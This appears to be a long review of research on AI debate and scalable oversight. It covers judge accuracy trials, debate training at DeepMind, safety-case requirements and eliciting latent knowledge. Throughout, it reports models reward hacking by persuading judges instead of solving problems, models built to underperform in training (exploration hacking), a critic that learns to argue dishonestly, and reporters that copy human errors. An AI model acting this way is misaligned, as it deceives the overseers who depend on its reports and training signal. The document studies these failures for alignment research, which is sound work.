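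In another case, a critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for n = 0 in the program. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, although a quick look at the code would have confirmed it.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, the kind of mistake that reward hacking exploits. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later speeches, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. These trials show little sign that untrained debaters use extra rounds to narrow a dispute, which the theory requires them to do. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether training would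 change this.

Five pairings are too few to settle the question. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and in the two failures the critic had no advantage and the judge did less checking, so it is unclear which of these factors mattered more. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain for Qwen3.5-122B from 14.0 points to 7.3. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be lying, but these critics were free to give their own verdicts.

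Still, the explanation fits most of the earlier results. Debate helps if the debaters have information the judge lacks and can present it in a form the judge can check. A genuine quotation from a story is easy to check, and so is an input that breaks a program. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, the debaters had no information it lacked, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the information it was given.

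### Judges who already have an opinion

People have more prior beliefs about most questions than about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. GPT-4o made the arguments and had reference sources to cite.

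Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate helped mainly because judges who started with the right answer were less likely to abandon it. When a consultant argued for a false claim to a judge who had the right answer, the judge switched to the wrong one about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics also improved by about seven points after a debate, but they improved after a consultancy too, and for them the difference between the methods could have been due to chance.

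*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar trial on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side took three short turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

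The 16-point rise slightly overstates how much the debates helped. The debate group started below 50% on two-option questions, so guessing at random would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. However, the debate group finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, and these readers had no verified quotations to rely on.

Combining people's individual verdicts helped more than having them discuss the debate in groups. When the researchers combined verdicts by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the debate were 63.0% accurate beforehand and 62.2% accurate afterwards.

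Arguing for the truth may give a debater only a small advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), single models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people weren't confident of their answer, the models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. They were less persuasive arguing for a falsehood only when people were already confident of the truth. Such confidence offers little protection, because people gave just 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. No opponent argued back in these conversations, so the study doesn't measure how much one would help.

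### Twenty minutes of research

A judge who knows that a model is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

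People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' research made them more confident in its answer. One participant reasoned that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing had specifically disputed it. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the points would have steered a non-expert towards the right answer.

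Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an encouraging result from 2022, in which people who talked to a model did better on general-knowledge questions than either did alone. In those transcripts, the people who ended up with the right answer had asked the model fewer questions. They may simply have answered when they knew and deferred when they didn't. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts a model's word on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time, will score

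0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%.

That score is higher than the model's, even though the person catches none of the model's mistakes. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the person contributes nothing and the score falls to 75%.

The main experiment didn't involve debate. In a smaller one with GPT-3.5, people who had read a one-turn argument for each side were right 73% of the time after chatting with the model, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method did better than with open consultancy by a frontier model. The trials with COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar technologies aren't such tests, because both used assigned rather than open consultancy as the comparison.

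### Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person

People can't give all the verdicts that training needs, so most judges will be models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports figures for both human and model judges. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading a debate, and p, the probability of a change at least this large if debate made no difference.

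| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy could be chance, and even after it, the model was right far more often than the people were. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so they had less to gain from a debate. The study is therefore a weak test of whether people are better judges than models. It does show that a debate can make a small model much less accurate, since Gemma 3 4B went from fairly good to no better than guessing.

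Whether a model can replace a human judge also depends on what the verdict is for. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged the COVID-19 debates almost exactly as accurately as people did, at 69.8% against 70.1%. Yet the model and the person gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 58%

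of claims. GPT-4o's verdict was therefore only a rough guide to what a particular person would conclude.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to answer as someone with the participant's age, politics and views on COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the actual participant was 66.1%, slightly lower than before. This prompting would help a developer who only wants correct verdicts, but not one who wants to predict what people would decide after hearing the arguments. For that, the developer would have to train the judge on real human verdicts.

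Models assigned a belief can also react to a debate differently from people who actually hold it. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, the researchers prompted models to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with such a belief fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

Adding AI judges helped only if they differed from each other. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even when they didn't have to agree, a judge who alone held the true belief gave in to the other two more often than a judge who alone held the false one. In panels of seven judges with varied models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers didn't test whether the gain came from varying the models, the personas or both.

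### Passing the verdicts on to a stronger model

A judge's verdicts contain mistakes, but a strong model trained on them may not copy them all. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The weak model plays the part of people supervising a system more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by the share of the gap in accuracy that the strong model recovers:

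(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to improve the labels that smaller models produce for training a larger one. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued over whether an answer was right. Four 7-billion-parameter models each learned the task from examples with different debates attached, and the researchers trained the larger model on the average of their labels.

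| Task | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary labels | Strong model, labels from debate | Strong model, correct answers | Gap recovered, ordinary labels | Gap recovered, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 76% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
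| Human preferences (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

The last two columns look impressive because the gaps are narrow. Debate added 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy, and on human preferences even the model trained on correct answers performed at about chance. Much of the gain also came from averaging. With a single weak model that had learned from debates, the strong model recovered 50%, 56%, 39% and 35% of the gap on the four tasks, not far above the result for ordinary labels.

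Lang and colleagues got better labels from debate than from consultancy or a one-turn version of market making, in which the strong model argued for whichever answer the weak model had rejected. Debates of more than three turns made the results worse, because the strong model, which had 14 billion parameters, lost track of the argument. The strong model was also only twice the size of its supervisor, which already answered 90% of the science questions correctly.

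## Whether training reaches the honest outcome

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't establish that training will reach it. Training changes a model a little at a time, in whatever direction has recently earned more reward. Suppose a critic wins some debates by complaining about skipped steps. It would win more if it learned to work out examples on which the solution fails, but its first attempts contain mistakes, so the judge stops trusting it and its reward falls. Training then pushes it back to its old complaints. The critic is stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps although a large one would. The proofs are about global equilibria, where no change of any size would help either player.

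### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what evidence would close this gap. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate, and the first part of the argument is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. This breaks down into several claims:

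| Claim | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Players of realistic size could be at the global equilibrium | A proof, which depends on the debate protocol |
| Training has stopped improving the players | Diminishing returns, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak: algorithms can quickly solve similar games that are small enough to write out as a table |
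| Training hasn't stopped at a merely local equilibrium | None |
| The model isn't steering training by avoiding some strategies | None yet, only ideas for getting it |
| The model isn't manipulating the training updates themselves | An assumption that it isn't capable enough |

There is now a proof for prover-estimator debate, but it shows only that a suitable estimator exists, not that training would find it. Diminishing returns are easy to observe, but they don't show that training has reached the honest outcome, because a reward curve also flattens at a local equilibrium. The result about tables is weak because nobody could list every argument a language model might make. Buhl and colleagues also warn that turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments might take enormous trees of subclaims.

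The fifth claim is about exploration hacking. A model learns only from what it tries, so if it never uses a good counterargument, training can't reinforce that counterargument. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to hold back in this way. The models resisted training on the chosen tasks but performed normally on related ones. In small debate experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

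One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back before. The check would also give some evidence about local equilibria, but only if the extra training can find moves that the original training missed. More exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things. Otherwise, the model will find more ways to fool the judge.

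In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau said that showing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking. The written sketch is more cautious and calls the view that exploration hacking is the main way to miss the equilibrium "mostly a hunch". The alignment team at UK AISI, the same institute, lists ways of showing convergence among the research it wants to do or fund.

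### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Early attempts to train debaters had modest results. One that Anthropic described in 2023 didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a gain of four percentage points on questions about stories. Its debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the study tested whether better debaters help a judge, not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

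Kenton and colleagues tested the second question at Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights they kept fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems. The larger model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon rose above it.

The larger model played both debaters, with different prompts:

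1. Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared model using attempts from both roles.

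Both debaters could reason privately at any length before writing. For comparison, the researchers trained one version with the same judge but no Bob, and another that was rewarded for matching the correct answers. Apart from rewarding that second version, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, then

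MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose Alice gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. At first, the judge accepts 126 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 72% and an MCC of 0.61. Later, Alice writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts 138 of the right answers and 48 of the wrong ones. Approval rises to 93%, while the MCC falls to 0.33. Alice's reward has gone up, although she is no better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking.

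### Two points higher, and no collapse

The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems kept out of training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate therefore closed

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. That percentage is rough, because the top of the gap comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point lower, the share would have been 57%, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident. It treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although whether an attempt succeeds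 depends mostly on how hard the problem is.

Without a critic, accuracy soon began to fall from its peak while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to write text meant to sway the judge instead of solving the problem. Less than a third of the way through training, one such trick appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge also became more superficial, and its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

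On tasks with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. The table shows the version without a critic at its peak accuracy of 72.6%, and a developer who trained it for too long would get a lower accuracy.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same problem on school mathematics. When models were trained on a judge's verdicts with no opponent, the judge's pass rate rose from about 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed low. Models rewarded for exact answers didn't show this inflation. The errors weren't specific to one judge, so a stronger judge or a more varied panel wouldn't have caught them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process counteracts this.

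Slower learning may explain part of the benefit credited to the critic. To keep debate training stable, the researchers made each update a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of the training examples taught Alice to solve problems. Alice therefore learned more slowly, which would have delayed reward hacking even if Bob had been useless. But slower learning alone should stretch out both the rise and the fall in accuracy. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held up for most of the rest, whereas without a critic it dropped soon after its peak. Running the version without a critic with equally small updates would make the comparison cleaner.

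Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge even sooner. Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it raised accuracy further, almost to the level of a one-critique debate with the normal judge. The extra reply made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because a judge that can't solve the problem gains more from hearing both sides.

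### Whether the players stopped changing

Training two opponents against each other can make them cycle through strategies without settling. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice mostly shows heads, Bob learns to show tails, so Alice switches to tails, and Bob then switches to heads. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random, but neither has to keep doing so.

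*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the classical result for fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player responds to the opponent's past choices. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's average behaviour over the whole history converges to equilibrium. But the players' latest strategies may never settle, as happens in matching pennies. This is a problem for AI training because, as *GARIP* (2026) points out, developers normally keep the last network, not an average of all the earlier ones.

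A steady win rate between the current Alice and the current Bob doesn't rule out cycling, since both could be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each saved version of Alice against the Bob from the same point in training and against Bobs from 5% of the training run earlier and later.

If Alice is still learning, a later version of her should do better than an earlier one against the same Bob. This held for roughly the first 40% of training, and the equivalent held for Bob for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither showed a consistent advantage over earlier versions. The researchers also saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new version would keep beating slightly older opponents because it had adapted to them.

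The test is good evidence that the players had roughly stopped changing, although a slow cycle could be hard to see over such short intervals. It supports the second claim in the safety case, that training has stopped improving the players, but it can't show that they reached the global equilibrium. Accuracy levelled off below what the model achieved when trained on correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

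The experiment gives less evidence on whether a model could steer its own training. In one test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Alice did so at first, but training for reward overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They rely on starting with models that aren't already misaligned enough to collude.

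### The critic that learned to win

Training did not make Bob honest. In most runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not it was right. A different prompt, to make the strongest case against her, led to the same behaviour. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

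Kenton and colleagues think this is partly how debate should work. Developers will use only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue like a zealous lawyer as long as Alice learns to give answers that survive his attacks. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires both players to be honest at equilibrium. The DeepMind experiment did not meet that standard, because it reached a stable outcome in which the solver was more accurate but the players were not both honest.

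The lawyer comparison also gives Bob too much credit. Much of his persuasion relied on superficial tactics, such as emphatic formatting and claims that an error was beyond dispute. When the researchers let him write as much as he liked, he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. He also moves second, so he can adapt his attack to her solution, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players.

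The word limits fixed this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers had to find the right limits by trial and error, and it would be much harder to tell whether a limit was working on a task with no answer key.

To find out what was holding Bob back, the researchers trained him separately, using the correct answers and a frozen Alice. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So Bob could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for him to learn much from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

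Part of the difficulty may come from the task. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with faulty reasoning can still end in the right answer. So even if Bob exposes a real error, the judge may have to work out the answer itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Mathematics is also an easier setting than those that most need oversight, because its answers are definite. In open-ended research or questions of value, plausible falsehoods may be much harder to recognise. The judge was only moderately weaker than the model it supervised and had similar training.

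### A solver that improves while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time but got a different result. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to harshly criticize every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the reward only has to be higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. After the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 50% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops from 78% to 59%, but a right solution still receives 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.4 before, so training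 still favors right solutions. If the critic wins nearly every debate, that difference almost disappears, which may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

The word limits probably account for much of the contrast between the two experiments, since DeepMind's critic also came to dominate without them. Kenton and colleagues emphasise a different reason, which is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions. Wells and colleagues therefore restricted its private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement, a restriction the DeepMind model didn't need. Some of the rise in accuracy may reflect the model learning to work within that restriction.

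### Whether the critic needs training at all

In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment wanted a cheaper way to test debate protocols than training the debaters, so they generated many attempts and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question.

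The solver's strategy is to draw n solutions at random, with replacement, and keep the one that scores highest. The solution ranked k out of 50, where 50 is the best, is then the final choice with a probability of

(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n.

The chance of choosing one of the ten best-scoring solutions is 20% with one draw and 89% with ten. Raising n therefore imitates a solver that has trained harder to get high scores from the judge. The critic likewise draws critiques and keeps the one that leaves the solution with the lowest score.

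On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge favored lowered accuracy. With a critic, the same selection raised accuracy, and letting the solver reply raised it further. Selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference compared with using ordinary ones. The pattern was similar for visual puzzles, except that accuracy rose even without a critic. On formal proofs, letting the solver reply made results worse, and giving it more tokens to think with worked better than a debate.

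The individual programming problems help explain the small average effect. On five of the ten, stronger critiques helped because they included a worked example on which the program failed, while weaker ones contained unsuccessful attempts at one. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no such example, and selecting them made the solver less accurate. With so few problems, a small average benefit would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

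This seems to conflict with DeepMind's result. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the two together. The most likely explanation is the difference between selection and training. Reinforcement learning has thousands of chances to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses and can discover a trick that works on every question, which selection can't do because it treats each question separately.

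Another DeepMind experiment supports this. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's mathematical skill carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to please the judge suffered much less. They concluded that learning to fool a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a better critic may become useful only once the solver has started to exploit the ordinary critic.

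### Training the prover and the estimator

None of these experiments used the protocols designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training for prover-estimator debate by updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, because the prover commits to its strategy first. The prover then learns against an estimator that has already adapted. DeepMind instead trained both players at once, in a single model.

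Guan and Hou (2026) tried a version of this schedule in *When Debate Fails*. Their prover and estimator, both language models with one billion parameters, debated questions about long stories. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. A stronger model labeled the final subclaims true or false.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed during training, so a frozen copy would probably have done about as well. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

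Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists, and they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory and the way language models learn. The general point is right, but their experiment is weak evidence for the structural explanation. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even when it could read the story. Because the models played the game so poorly, the experiment can't show whether more capable models would reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and suggest first training the estimator by itself until its probabilities are reliable.

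The choice of protocol could also make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, each player's best strategy depends on what the other is doing, so training has to adjust the two strategies to each other. In the simpler protocol by Li and colleagues, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. A debater would therefore have a reason to become more honest even while its opponent was still playing badly, provided the judge made no mistakes and the training signal was strong enough to detect.

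## Whether a correct prediction of the judge is a correct answer

A model that predicts a judge perfectly will also reproduce the judge's mistakes. Training can therefore converge on stable verdicts that are false.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one that looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond.

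If the system correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show, its calculations must somehow reflect the hacking. To find out whether the diamond is really there, developers could add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the rest of the model's calculations. They would train it on cases where people can tell what happened and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder cases.

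This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
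| The camera shows a theft | No | No |
| The diamond is gone, but the camera shows it in place | No | Yes |

If people label 1,000 easy cases correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both match all 1,000 labels, so training doesn't favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. If people get ten labels wrong in a predictable way, the simulator still matches all 1,000, but the direct translator matches only 990. More data of the same kind would increase the simulator's lead.

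There is some evidence that models contain information missing from their outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. But a probe also needs training, and on questions that nobody can check, developers face the same choice between explaining the labels by the correct answer and explaining them by the judge's opinion.

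### Better labels

The obvious remedy is to train on cases that would fool an ordinary judge. For example, a person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way observers would miss, and then label the case truthfully. This catches a reporter that copies a careless observer, but not one that copies an observer thorough enough to check for every software flaw a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

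Debate and amplification could improve the judge further, but Christiano and colleagues argue that even if both worked perfectly, the system might still know things the judge does not. The system learned about the world through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. People learn by arguing and experimenting, and even with AI help they might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed judge that developers have the resources to produce, and still be wrong wherever the system knows more than that judge.

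Imitative generalisation, the method from "Learning the prior", searches for the notes that would help people make the best predictions. But those notes might describe the world without any concept of a diamond, and then people wouldn't know how to use them to answer the question about the diamond.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however likely it is to work in practice. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later held a contest for better ideas. One entry that received an honourable mention would reward a reporter for giving different answers in two worlds with identical footage, which a human simulator can't do. This method would still need a way to ensure that the answers differ because of the diamond and not an irrelevant detail.

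### What feedback alone can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. A weather model that misinterprets its data can give an answer that is honest but not truthful.

According to one theorem, if the judge makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model capable enough to get the best possible reward will simulate the judge. A second theorem covers a judge who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. In that case, a training method that has no preference among models that do equally well in training may produce a simulator instead of an honest model.

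The second result is only about what may happen. In practice, training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, so developers could try to make the honest one easier to find. The theorems also assume that models and people describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover the problem of notes that don't mention diamonds.

### Making honesty the simpler solution

Christiano tried to make training favour honest answers over predictions of human answers in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He measures a model's complexity as the length in bits of its shortest description, and assumes that training favours short descriptions. Suppose describing the world takes a trillion bits. The world includes people, so a model that predicts their answers needs only about 1,000 more bits to look those answers up. An honest model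 has to translate between its own concepts and human language, which might take 10,000 more bits, so training would favour the model that predicts people's answers.

His idea is to make the translation pay for itself. The model gets two outputs, or heads, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers. The description comes in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
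2. Fill in the rest of the world, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

Very few of the possible descriptions of people would make them use language correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 would, the condition rules out all the others and saves 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

the same as for the model that only predicts people.

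That makes the two models equally easy to find, and amplification is supposed to make the honest one easier. Developers add questions that people's simple answers get wrong, and label them using a more careful process with extra recordings and amplification. A model that predicts the simple answers no longer fits the labels, so a model would have to predict the careful process instead, which includes copies of the model itself. Christiano hoped that simulating several copies of itself would be harder for a model, taking perhaps 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, so that the honest model would need 1,000 fewer bits.

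The labels must also contain no errors the model could recognise, because even a small advantage in fitting the labels would eventually outweigh simplicity. Christiano suggests having people reject an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. He admits in the discussion under his post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that this still has a lot of problems, and adds that the model could help explain where a label went wrong.

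He thought it relatively unlikely that the details would hold up, and his follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, describes a case the method doesn't seem to handle. The AI may think in concepts that people don't have, so to answer honestly it needs a mapping from its concepts to theirs. It could avoid needing that mapping by predicting the video and then working out what a person would infer from it, which could take fewer bits even with the two-stage trick.

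*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by someone who worked on the idea with Christiano, lists further failures. One version requires the heads to agree only on questions that people should be able to understand. A model can meet this requirement by describing people who understand nothing, with "rocks for brains". The requirement is then so easy to meet that it may not save enough bits to offset the bits the translation needs. The post calls this problem basically fatal to that version, and has no satisfactory fix for several others.

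### Mistakes that more time does not remove

Wrong labels do little harm if the judge errs at random, because a model can't predict the errors and the simplest pattern in the labels may still be the truth. Systematic errors, which the judge repeats on similar questions even with more time or better arguments, can be easy for a model to learn. For example, "approve whatever agrees with me" is a very simple pattern. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that training concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

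Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) changes the debate so that the honest side doesn't need the judge to be right every time. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, may overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

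Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's case for the safety of a bridge depends on a single question about a bolt, Bob can overrule the judge on that question and win. If her case depends on 300 separate measurements, any 150 of which would be enough, he can't defeat it.

But if only 60 of the 10,000 questions are about the bridge, Bob can overrule the judge on all of them, so the protection against error could rule out true answers to any narrow question. A commenter raised this objection using the harder problem of whether a particular program ever stops running.

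Irving also points out that a judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters ask, because the debaters may steer towards strange ones. The 1% error rate has to be measured on a known set of questions, and developers may not know which set to use.

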